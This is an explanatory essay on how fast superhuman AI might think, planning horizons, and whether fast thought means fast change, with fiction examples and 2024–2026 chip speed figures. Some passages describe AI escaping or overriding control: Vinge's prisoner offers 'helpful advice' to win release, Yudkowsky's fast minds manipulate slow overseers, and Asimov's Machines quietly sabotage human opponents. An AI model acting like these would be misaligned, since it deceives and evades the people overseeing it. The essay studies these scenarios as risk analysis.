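# Thinking speed and planning horizon in superhuman AI, and the assumption that fast thought means fast change

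## Subjective speed, planning horizon and the speed-of-thought assumption

Much writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking, assumes that a machine mind will think thousands or millions of times faster than a person and change the world correspondingly fast. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the blogger Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer program that copies a human brain closely enough to think as it did, running ten thousand times faster than the original. The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup fall towards the carpet for what feels like several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a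 nap. At a million times human speed, a mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Most of this arithmetic holds up. At 10,000 times human speed, three seconds gives the emulation more than eight hours with the book, and a four-hour afternoon gives it about four and a half years of unbroken work on the thesis. The teacup figure is a little generous, since a cup that falls one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter for the emulation. The replacement cup is a bigger problem, because if the shop delivers the next day, the emulation waits 27 years for it. Faster thought speeds up writing the thesis but not the delivery, and a good part of the dispute over fast minds concerns how many worthwhile tasks would speed up with thought and how many would still have to wait for physical processes.

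Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind does. One subjective year is the amount of thinking a person does in a year. Calendar time is the time on clocks in the outside world. The speed ratio, k, is subjective time divided by calendar time, so a mind with k = 1,000 does a thousand years of human thinking in one calendar year.

| k | Subjective time in one calendar second | Subjective time in one calendar day | Calendar time for one subjective year |
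|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 seconds | 30 days | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | 116 days | 27,000 years | 3 seconds |

For an emulation, k is easy to work out. The program goes through the same steps as the brain, so hardware that runs it twice as fast doubles k. Other AI systems do not go through the brain's steps, so finding k means timing a machine and a person on the same mental task. The result depends heavily on the task, so a single k for "AI" hides a wide range. In the discussion under Ege Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), one commenter puts language models, the programs behind chatbots, at roughly twenty times human speed in writing text, and computers at ten billion times or more in multiplying whole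 numbers.

The human side of the ratio is also hard to pin down. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* describes work by the neurobiologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimate that human information processing tops out at around 10 bits per second. Bit rates alone make a poor unit for k, because they do not show how much faster one mind thinks than another. The magazine compares the human figure with a good YouTube stream, which carries 8 million bits per second but does no thinking.

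### What "thinks faster" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and arguments about fast minds often slide from one to another.

Felt duration is how long a stretch of time seems to the mind living through it, which differs from subjective time as defined above. People often misjudge how much time has passed, and a stimulant can make thoughts race without speeding up the brain's basic operations. A program with no experiences could still have k = 1,000, because k measures only how much thinking is done. Bostrom's image of the slow teacup is partly about how time feels, but the thesis is not about felt duration.

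Serial speed is how fast a system completes steps that must follow one another, such as the lines of a long proof. Throughput is the total thinking that all parallel copies do per unit of time. If n copies each run at speed ratio k, together they do n × k subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, but no single train of thought gets further than k years. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Erdil makes the same distinction for language models. A machine can handle many users' requests at once, but it produces each answer one token (about three quarters of an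 English word) at a time, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

Another measure is the time to finish a task, which is calendar time from start to result, including every wait for something outside the mind. *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story about the next few years of AI, shows how far this can differ from the other measures. According to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*, by March 2027 the fictional company at its centre runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer at a serial speed thirty times that of a human. Their throughput is equivalent to well over a million human programmers, but overall progress is only four times faster because the company is short of computing power. The fourfold figure is the forecasters' guess, but even though they expect AI to advance very fast, they predict that progress will speed up much less than thought.

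### Bostrom's three forms and Vinge's two

Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a mind to be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, but much faster; his simplest example is a brain emulation. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and is strongest on jobs that divide into parts. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, drawing on Bostrom's book, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three types to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

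Speed superintelligence mainly involves serial speed, while collective superintelligence mainly involves throughput. Corporations are the closest existing thing to the collective form, although AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems far more powerful than any present human group. Corporations also show that throughput does little for reaction time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual would, but the company does no new thinking in that moment. Whatever intelligence it applied to shoplifting went into its procedures, perhaps over months or years. The post argues more generally that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective one, since it loses nothing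 to communication and never has to divide up a job. It considers one exception, the variety of knowledge in a group, but mostly discounts it because one fast mind could try varied approaches at different times.

The quality of thought is harder to quantify than its speed, because there is no scale for it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. He admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. To argue that it must be different, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach even one human insight after a thousand subjective years of living as a dog. The original paper adds that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's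 mind before speeding it up, but the magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, omits this remark.

Vinge thought even the weak kind of superintelligence could be dangerous. He imagines a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of subjective time, he says, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to offer that also led to release. Three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. He also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that ratio is tens of thousands of subjective years. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow.

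Bostrom and Vinge differ on what speed could achieve. Bostrom holds that the three forms have different direct reach, because each is good at different tasks, but the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others. A fast human-level mind could spend subjective centuries working out how to make a better mind. That seems plausible for an emulated AI researcher, since human researchers already work on the problem. It does not hold for Vinge's dog, because a large k only multiplies what a mind can already do, and extra time does not help with a problem wholly beyond that mind.

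### Planning horizon: goals, forecasts and tasks

People also usually assume that a superhuman mind will plan very far ahead. The term "planning horizon" covers three quantities that need separate names. The goal horizon is how far into the future a system's goals extend. The forecast horizon is how far ahead it predicts better than a simple baseline, such as the long-run average. The task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled human would need.

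A retired forester plants oaks that nobody will fell for 120 years, so her goal horizon is over a century, well past her own death. Her forecast horizon for rain is about a week, because beyond that her predictions are no more reliable than the seasonal averages. Working alone, she succeeds four times out of five at day-long jobs such as fencing a small plot, but she would probably fail to build a barn, which would take a skilled builder a month. Her task horizon at 80 percent success is therefore a day. A better weather service would lengthen her forecast horizon but not her task horizon. The weather service itself has a forecast horizon but no goals of its own.

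Task horizon is measured in human working time, while goal and forecast horizons are measured in calendar time. A system that finishes an eight-hour job in five minutes therefore has a task horizon of eight hours. A mind with k = 10,000 would experience about 820 subjective years in a calendar month, so it could deliberate over a plan for subjective centuries and still have a short goal horizon.

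### The assumption in three premises

In its narrow sense the speed-of-thought assumption is the premise that a mind that thinks k times faster achieves results in the world about k times sooner. The arguments that use it usually need more than that, and it helps to state the whole as three premises:

1. The speed premise: AI systems will have a large k.
2. The returns premise: more thinking per calendar day yields proportionally more results.
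3. The response premise: people will be unable to respond in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, state the speed premise in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book. They compare transistors with neurons and conclude that AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person on existing hardware, and that physics may allow it to think millions or billions of times faster. *LLMs can be faster*, on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, makes the more cautious claim that AI systems may end up much faster than people even if they never become much more intelligent.

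The classic argument for the returns premise is again Vinge's, and it is an analogy. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which works only through trials in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations faster still would open an equally large gap between themselves and humans, and that the result might be a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He moves from the returns premise to the response premise in a few lines, and takes for granted that the simulations are good enough to replace real-world trials.

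Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, combines the speed and response premises in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He describes showing people a slow-motion film, then asking them to imagine AI that makes decisions and acts ten million times faster than humans, for ten million subjective years, while humans stand about like plants or rocks. He had tried the comparison on about thirty people, half of them with the film, and found it more persuasive than any one story of disaster. One commenter worked out from the frame rates that the film is probably slowed by a factor of only 26. If so, the film shows a far smaller difference in speed than the one Critch asks people to imagine, yet the people in it already look nearly helpless.

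The premises can fail separately. Vinge's prisoner needs a large k and slow jailers, but he does not need proportional returns, since one good idea is enough for him to escape. Even if a mind with k = 10,000 got its results only a hundred times sooner, which would make the returns premise false, governments would still face a century of change in a year. Conversely, results could come sooner in full proportion to thinking speed without catching anyone unprepared, if those who had to respond also had fast machines.

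Erdil rejects the speed premise, at least for the systems of early 2024. He argues that clock speeds mislead people about how quickly models think, and that machines' real advantage is working in parallel. Some of Critch's commenters also reject his figure of a ten-million-fold speed-up. One argues that a whole mind running that fast would produce too much heat. Another thinks a hundredfold speed-up is quite plausible and would leave Critch's argument mostly intact.

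The returns premise has drawn two kinds of objection. On his blog The Technium, *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". He says science also needs experiments, and experiments on living things take calendar time. Several of Critch's commenters make a similar point about machinery and about the people a fast AI would have to deal with. The second kind of objection is that more thinking may itself yield little. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claims that adding scientists now accomplishes almost nothing because the scientific community cannot absorb what they produce, while others reply that earlier scientists simply took the easy discoveries.

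The computer scientists Barak and Edelman deny the response premise in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that the people facing a far-sighted AI would have capable AI tools of their own.

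## Fast, slow and far-sighted minds in fiction

Many people first meet a fast mind in a novel or film, and at least one well-known argument about AI is a short story. A writer who puts such a mind in a plot has to decide practical details that an argument can skip, such as what the mind does while a person finishes a sentence and who builds the things it designs. The works below cover speed ratios from one-seventeenth to tens of billions, and some are more about long plans than quick thought.

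### Minds far faster than people

In Robert L. Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), a human expedition orbits a neutron star, the collapsed remnant of an exploded star, in the year 2050. The cheela, intelligent creatures with the mass of a person and the volume of a sesame seed, live on its surface. They live and think about a million times faster than humans. A cheela year passes in about 30 seconds and a cheela lifetime in about 40 minutes, the equivalent of 76 human years at that ratio.

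Live conversation is impractical, so the humans transmit parts of the ship's library and the cheela read them over generations. The first cheela reply to reach the ship arrives 70 minutes after the humans' first message, or about 130 years later for the cheela. Half a day after that, the cheela begin experimenting with gravity control. They die without the star's enormous gravity, so they can visit the human ship only once they have learned to take that gravity with them. The last exchange between the two species comes less than 24 hours after the first. By then the cheela are far ahead of the humans. They decide that handing over their technology would stunt humanity's development, so they leave clues to it in hard-to-reach places and go their own way.

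The novel is misleading about AI in one respect, because Forward sped up the cheela's whole world along with their minds. Life on the star depends on reactions between atomic nuclei, which run about a million times faster than chemistry on Earth, so the cheela's crops and experiments are sped up as much as their thoughts. The only slow things they deal with are humans, whom they can manage without. An AI on Earth would think fast, but its crops and experiments would still take the usual time. *Dragon's Egg* therefore shows what happens when thought and physical processes speed up together, which is close to assuming the returns premise.

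In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", humans are the fast thinkers. In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half the bits form a single picture, and the next picture arrives ten years later. Physicists use a handful of these frames to work out much of the physics of the senders' universe, and become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation running on a computer there. Near the end, Yudkowsky writes that half a billion human years pass in three alien days. That makes k about 60 billion, so the ten years between frames last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens.

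In those three days the humans learn the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet and solve the aliens' version of protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. Then they send designs to alien laboratories and pay a gullible alien to mix vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble into tiny machines, which build more machines that let the humans act "at a reasonable speed".

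The humans in the story are also much cleverer than the aliens, so it is hard to tell whether speed or intelligence matters more to the outcome. Yudkowsky's stated moral is about intelligence. He argues that even Einstein extracted only a sliver of the information in what he observed, and that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a film of a falling apple. But half a billion years might have been enough for a duller humanity, while a brilliant one that thought at the aliens' pace would have had only a few days. One reader also objected to the moral, arguing that people could decode so thin a signal only because they had grown up with rich sensory data from elsewhere, and that a mind that had received only the signal would have had little to work with.

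In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. When he asks her name, she reads a book of baby names in two hundredths of a second and picks one. A person might need five hours, so she reads it nearly a million times faster. She still talks to Theodore at the pace of ordinary conversation. Late in the film he learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. If each conversation takes as much thought as it would take a person, they would together occupy less than one percent of a mind running a million times faster. Samantha's lack of a body is a greater difficulty. She arranges for a woman to stand in for her physically, and the evening goes badly. Near the end she compares her life with Theodore to a book whose words have drifted far apart, and then she and all the other operating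 systems leave.

Iain M. Banks set a series of novels in the Culture, a rich interstellar society in which AIs called Minds run the ships and vast artificial habitats. In a scholarly essay mainly on *Excession* (1996), Katarzyna Fetlińska writes that the Minds deal with citizens through terminals and humanoid or android avatars. In *Look to Windward* (2000), one Mind warns a composer not to confuse it with the silver body it is speaking through. "We are quicker; we live faster and more completely than you do," it tells him, in a passage reproduced on Quotewise. Banks doesn't say there how much quicker the Minds are.

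*Excession* handles the mismatch partly by giving humans little part in the plot. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Excession* compares it to children's books whose main characters are all animals, and counts only about three humans who matter. Even so, the Minds cannot do everything at the speed of thought. A Mind aboard a ship travels only as fast as the ship, and much of the suspense comes from journeys across interstellar space.

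### Minds that run as fast as someone can afford

Those writers say little about the cost of thinking fast. The Australian novelist Greg Egan makes it part of the plot of *Permutation City* (1994). By 2045, a clinic can scan a living brain and a computer can run the scan as software, called a Copy. Copies run seventeen times slower than the originals, so k is about 0.06. Paul Durham's Copy runs on a cubic metre of optical crystal with more than a billion processors. He does not know what city the computer is in, because the job went to the lowest bidder. If he looked at the real world through a robot's eyes, he would see human activity as a "lightning-fast blur".

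Durham's Copy takes a long shower, partly to spite his original by running up the computing bill. Twenty minutes of it take five hours and forty minutes outside. The original has far more serious powers over him. Before the Copy wakes, the original pauses him and hires someone to disable the function that would let the Copy shut himself down. Delays in the outside world do at least feel shorter to a slow mind. The Copy reflects that faster hardware will arrive seventeen times sooner for him than for his original, so a ten-year wait would feel like about seven months.

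The economist Robin Hanson has analyzed the same costs in nonfiction. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, he reasons that an emulated mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power, at about twice the price, but roughly the same amount of memory. Slowing a mind down therefore saves money only until memory makes up most of the cost. Hanson expects emulations to run at many different speeds depending on their work, with some living whole lives while others are starting on one thought.

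*Diaspora* (1997), also by Egan, opens in 2975, when most people are software. These "citizens" can think up to about 800 times faster than biological humans. In the first chapter, also published separately as *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), a newly forming mind comes across live pictures of lions on the savanna. They look "intractably frozen" to it, and it soon moves on to something else.

Citizens in *Diaspora* can change how fast they think, slowing down or stopping altogether until a chosen event occurs. Members of one community think so slowly that they can watch continents drift. A separate people, the gleisners, are software minds in robot bodies who keep to human pace because they believe the fast citizens have lost touch with the physical world. Two citizens who want to visit biological humans have to borrow abandoned gleisner bodies.

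Then astronomers discover that two neutron stars have collided and that the radiation will reach Earth within four days, which is almost nine years for citizens running at full speed. The same two citizens go back to urge the biological humans to upload themselves or at least take shelter. Many refuse or grasp the urgency too late, and some suspect a trick. The burst destroys the atmosphere and causes a mass extinction. The citizens had ample time to think about what to say, but their audience had only four days to come to trust them.

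The citizens also fail to forecast the disaster correctly. Their civilisation has lived through more than 700,000 subjective years by the time the novel opens, yet its best physics put the collapse about seven million years in the future. More thought along the same lines would not have helped much, because the theory was wrong and nobody had the observations to correct it. One community responds by sending a thousand copies of itself towards the stars to collect data.

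The asteroid scene in Egan's first chapter separates two of the planning horizons defined earlier. The gleisner robots use a laser to nudge an asteroid that might otherwise hit Earth in 300,000 years. They care about outcomes that far ahead, so their goal horizon is at least that long. Acting earlier would have taken less energy, but the asteroid's motion is chaotic and their models were not good enough, so their forecast horizon determined when they could act. The human-paced gleisners do the work, while the fast citizens come along to watch.

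### Slow answers and long plans

Deep Thought, the giant computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), takes seven and a half million years to answer the question of life, the universe and everything. It may still be a fast thinker, because a long enough calculation can keep even a very fast machine busy for ages. The answer is 42, but its builders never worked out what the question was. Deep Thought therefore designs a still greater computer, the Earth, to find the question over ten million years. Five minutes before the Earth finishes, a demolition fleet destroys it to make way for a hyperspace bypass. A mind that needs millions of years for a project has to survive other people's projects for just as long.

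Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) concerns four Machines, one for each region of the world, that plan the economy. Small things start to go wrong, such as a surplus of steel and a delay to a canal in Mexico. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, concludes that the Machines are making these errors on purpose. They slightly damage particular firms and careers to ease their human opponents out of positions of influence. When people ignore their advice, the Machines adjust their next advice to account for it.

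Thinking speed hardly matters to this plot. The Machines work at the pace of the world economy and through the managers who carry out their instructions. They have influence because people are used to obeying them and because their forecasts are accurate enough for tiny adjustments to have the intended effect years later. Asimov takes this accuracy for granted. *Diaspora* is stricter about prediction, since a civilisation far more advanced than Asimov's struggles to predict the path of one rock.

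Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) appeared a year before the essay in which he guessed that a fast human-like mind would burn out within weeks. The novel's superintelligent Powers exist only in the outer reaches of the galaxy, where Vinge's invented physics permits superhuman thought, and most fall silent within about a decade. Lesser civilisations do not know whether the Powers die or go on to something else. A decade need not be a short life for a Power, since a mind running at a million times human speed would experience ten million subjective years in that time. But a planner on a slow planet who made a hundred-year treaty with a Power could expect it to fall silent long before the treaty ended. The exception is the Blight, a malevolent Power that lies dormant in an ancient archive until human researchers revive it.

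### How a fast mind deals with a slow world

A one-day delay is subjectively much longer for some of these characters than for others. The table gives their approximate speed ratios and how much subjective time passes for each in a day if the mind keeps running at full speed.

| Mind | Speed ratio (k) | Subjective time in one calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| Durham's Copy in *Permutation City* | 1/17 | 85 minutes |
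| Citizens in *Diaspora* | up to 800 | 2.2 years |
| Samantha in *Her*, when reading | 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |
| The cheela in *Dragon's Egg* | 1,000,000 | 2,700 years |
| Humanity in "That Alien Message" | 60 billion | 170 million years |

The simplest way for a fast mind to handle delays is to wait. A single mind that can pause itself, as the citizens of *Diaspora* can, risks only what its rivals do in the meantime. Waiting is much harder for a whole society that stays awake. The cheela pass the human library down through generations. Yudkowsky freezes nearly all of humanity and leaves nine geniuses at a time in charge for millions of years. A commenter under *Alternate POV*, discussing an animated version of the story, explains that the plot needs something like this to keep society reasonably static for so long. A real AI that kept thinking through every delay could have the same difficulty,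 because after 2,700 subjective years it might no longer want what it had ordered one day earlier in outside time.

A fast mind can also slow down to match its company, which makes conversation easy but gives up the mind's advantage until the conversation ends. It gives up less by delegating the conversation to a small part of itself. Samantha can give Theodore a tiny share of her attention, and a Mind can leave an avatar to chat while the rest of it runs a world. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a Power called Old One uses a reconstructed human, Pham Nuwen, as its agent among people. In each case the delay matters little to the fast mind, but the conversation takes just as long, so if a person needs a week to make a decision, an avatar has to wait a week.

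Yudkowsky's humans speed up the outside world itself by building small machines that act quickly. (The cheela are born with small, fast bodies.) Of these plots, this one comes closest to justifying the speed-of-thought assumption, because once the machines exist, the fast minds no longer depend on slow hands, though they still need them once, to mix the vials. The machines are also the least familiar technology in any of these plots, apart from gravity control and faster-than-light travel.

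The remaining option is to withdraw, as Samantha and the cheela do, and perhaps the Powers. This may reflect the needs of storytelling more than how AI would behave. If a mind a million times faster than its neighbours stayed and took an interest in them, the author would soon have to describe a world that no reader could recognise. Samantha's departure lets the story leave Theodore's Los Angeles intact.

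### Delays that the plots leave out

Sandberg (2018), who examined the economics and risks of ever faster computation, warns that it may be hard to speed up a machine's interactions with the physical world, partly because large moving parts respond slowly. He also describes a widening gap between how fast computers run and how fast people can oversee them. Fiction tends to focus on this gap and overlook the physical limits.

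In "That Alien Message", design, manufacture, postal delivery and assembly take three days in total, with no failed batches or laboratory delays. The humans correctly calculate how proteins will behave in a universe they have never touched. In *Her*, nobody builds a data centre for a system that holds thousands of conversations at once, and when the operating systems outgrow their hardware, they write an upgrade that lets them run without matter. Banks and Vinge both let signals travel faster than light, which removes a communication delay that any large civilisation would otherwise face.

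The omission of social delays is less noticeable. The Culture put its Minds in charge long before *Excession* begins, so they need no permits and have no electorate to persuade before they build something. Asimov's managers already routinely follow the Machines' advice. Both authors skip the years when people would have argued over whether to hand over so much control. *Diaspora* leaves out less than the others, since the failure to win people's trust in time is central to its disaster, and *Permutation City* deals with the expense of computing from its first chapter.

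### Whether stories count as evidence

People do treat these books as forecasts. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *The future of AI*, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, recommends the Culture novels as the most accurate portrayal of a future with superintelligent AI. But Banks invented both the speed and the kindness of his Minds, so readers can't learn from the novels how likely either is. A vivid story can also make an outcome feel probable without adding any facts. Critch found his slow-motion film persuasive, for example, but it contains no information about AI.

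*Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can learn little from how often a subject turns up in fiction, and advises them not to anchor on fictional AI. One of its examples is H. G. Wells, who wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. He foresaw the weapon but got its speed badly wrong, since his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once. His mistake is a reason to be wary of taking a speed ratio from a novel.

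Yudkowsky, one of the two writers who gave this advice, also wrote "That Alien Message". The story is compatible with the advice because it is a parable, which can explain what he thinks a large advantage in speed and intelligence would mean without being a prediction. That leaves open whether it gives a sceptic any argument to assess.

Fiction can arguably help test claims about how quickly a superintelligence could act, because a storyteller has to describe how it acts and give some idea of how long each step takes. Without those details, nobody can check the claim that it "would find a way" to act quickly. The research group AI Impacts relies on this in its own short stories about the future of AI. According to its *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), the writers post drafts for comment and invite criticism, especially of departures from realism, to improve later versions. *AI 2027*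 is a more elaborate scenario with a similar aim, and has explicit estimates behind its plot.

Criticism of this kind can remove mistakes from a story, but a plot with twenty steps may survive an expert's objections to every step and still be improbable, because all twenty have to happen. The criticism is useful because it shows which steps the conclusion depends on. The three days in "That Alien Message" depend on how long it takes to make a protein to order and how often a new design works on the first attempt. Biologists can answer both questions for laboratories on Earth. If each order takes two weeks and the first three designs fail, the plan takes at least eight weeks, however fast the humans think.

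## How fast AI systems think now

The best-known argument that machine minds could be very fast compares neurons with computer chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while the clock that sets the pace of an ordinary chip ticks about two billion times a second. That is ten million times as often, so a machine made of such chips might think ten million times faster than a person.

Critch's ten-million-fold figure comes from the same kind of comparison. Slowed by that much, a two-second reach for a cup of coffee would seem to take more than seven months, and Critch's slow-motion film would look like a photograph. According to a commenter under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a 2010 debate with Hanson, saying that computers already had the speed and lacked only the brain's algorithm, because they were still running "spreadsheet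 algorithms".

One tick of a processor's clock or one firing of a neuron does very little, so to get a speed ratio we need to know how many of each it takes to produce something useful. That is fairly easy to estimate for language models.

### From clock ticks to tokens

Erdil made the estimate in January 2024 for NVIDIA's A100 AI chip. A language model is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. For every token, the chip has to go through the whole stack, finishing each layer before it starts the next. The table lists Erdil's figures, from a single tick up to a token.

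| Step | Approximate time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the chip's nearest memory | 20 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Reading from the next nearest | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| The quickest possible matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds | 140,000 |
| One token | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

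The last row assumes a model with about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model writes 50 tokens a second.

Erdil also compares the computing power of brains and chips. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as the H100, the successor to the A100, but uses 20 watts compared with the H100's 700. A leading model in early 2024 needed between 10^11 and 10^12 operations per token, so a computer as powerful as the brain could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He prefers to compare total computing power, and says there would be a good case for calling AI thought faster in some important sense if all the world's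 AIs did orders of magnitude more operations than all the world's brains.

His count of clock ticks is enough to refute the ten-million-fold figure for the language models he describes. His conclusion that these models were no faster than people is less well supported. He calls 50 tokens a second "not too far from human reading speed", but it comes to about 2,250 words a minute, and most people read at around 250. The comparison of raw power is also flawed, as one commenter points out, because the number of operations inside a brain is only an upper limit on what its thinking requires. Another process might reach the same answers with far fewer.

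The limit of 50 tokens a second also assumes that the operator keeps costs down by keeping the whole chip busy, which is why each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. With the quickest possible multiplication, 200 steps would take less than a millisecond, allowing about 1,100 tokens a second. A large model could not quite reach that speed on A100s, because each layer would have to be spread over many chips, which take time to exchange results. But Erdil's figures still allow a large speed-up for anyone willing to leave some of the hardware's capacity unused.

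### Special hardware and the quality of thought

In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a fast but wasteful chip design. Every connection in the brain has its own physical wiring, whereas a chip reuses a limited number of multiplying units, about 560,000 on an H100 by the engineer's count, for different parts of the model. He suggested giving each of a model's 175 billion connections its own unit. This would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, but he estimates that the result could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

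Erdil called this speculative and doubted that so much silicon could sustain a high clock speed. The engineer did not expect anyone to build it soon either. Companies make more money from slower systems whose users share the hardware, and the models of early 2024 tended to go wrong within a few minutes, so a faster one would have gone wrong sooner. Still, the engineer's argument shows that the speed of a language model depends partly on how much someone will pay for it.

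Erdil's other defence is that speed means little without quality. A program can produce random tokens very quickly, for example. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote faster than its successor GPT-4, but he thinks it is fair to say that GPT-4 "thinks faster" on hard tasks. Other commenters agreed that quality matters but drew a different conclusion. One suggested comparing people and machines only on tasks that both can do, and estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times faster on those tasks.

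A machine can also match people at a task while working more slowly than they do. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when the supercomputer Deep Blue played at about the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. He argues that a program on a home computer could also have played at the level of the best humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time per move than human players had. A commenter disputes how far extra time would have helped, partly because home computers had so little memory. If Erdil is right, home computers went through a stage when they could play top-level chess but only slowly, with k well below one. AI systems could go through the same stage on the hardest tasks they take on next, if they succeed only by searching for a long time.

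### Ways to cut the delay

Gwern makes the most detailed case that language models could be much faster in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*. He starts from a program-writing task that a mid-sized model finished in 1.5 seconds, running at 1,500 tokens a second on chips that Cerebras designs for speed. He lists ten ways to reduce that time.

Some of the possible speedups reduce the number of tokens a model has to produce. A programming language designed for AI could express a whole program in a few tokens, and the model could cut its reasoning to a fraction of the length. Others make the model smaller or shallower by storing its weights less precisely, removing parts that matter little or merging several layers into one. A system could also prepare for a user's likely replies while it waits for the real one. The rest are hardware changes, such as running chips faster with stronger cooling,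 building a particular model's weights permanently into a chip, and computing with light.

Gwern wouldn't be surprised if these changes together cut the task from 1,500 milliseconds to about 10. This is a guess, and he admits that he can hardly think of a use for complicated programs written so quickly. The combined speedup may also be smaller than the product of the individual ones, since a model that already thinks in very few steps gains less from further shortening. Most of the changes have a drawback, such as less flexibility, lower accuracy or higher cost. Even so, his estimate is much easier to connect to real engineering than a ratio of clock speeds, and some of his suggestions have since appeared in working systems.

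### Token rates in 2026

In February 2026 the start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with a single model built into it, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Taalas says the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The same model runs at about 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on chips from Groq, another specialist, according to The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. The programmer Simon Willison decided against posting a video of the demonstration because the text appeared so fast that the video would have looked like a screenshot (Willison 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

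The chip's speed comes with trade-offs. Taalas stores each of the model's numbers in only three or six bits, which saves space but loses precision. Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion of these numbers, while Wccftech puts today's leading models at up to a trillion. Taalas says a set of 30 chips runs DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, at 12,000 tokens a second. But a chip with a built-in model can't switch to a better one, and a model can look old within a few months.

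OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a less drastic approach the same month, a smaller version of its main programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI reported that it worked well for quick edits, but users still had to accept a smaller model to get that speed. That changed in August, when OpenAI offered a small group of customers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, at up to 750 tokens a second (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

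The gain comes mostly from moving less data. An ordinary AI chip keeps most of the model in separate memory and has to fetch it repeatedly as the model generates text. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory, as Er (2026) explains in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* on the company's blog. The model's weights stay on the wafers, and each token passes through the model's layers from one wafer to the next.

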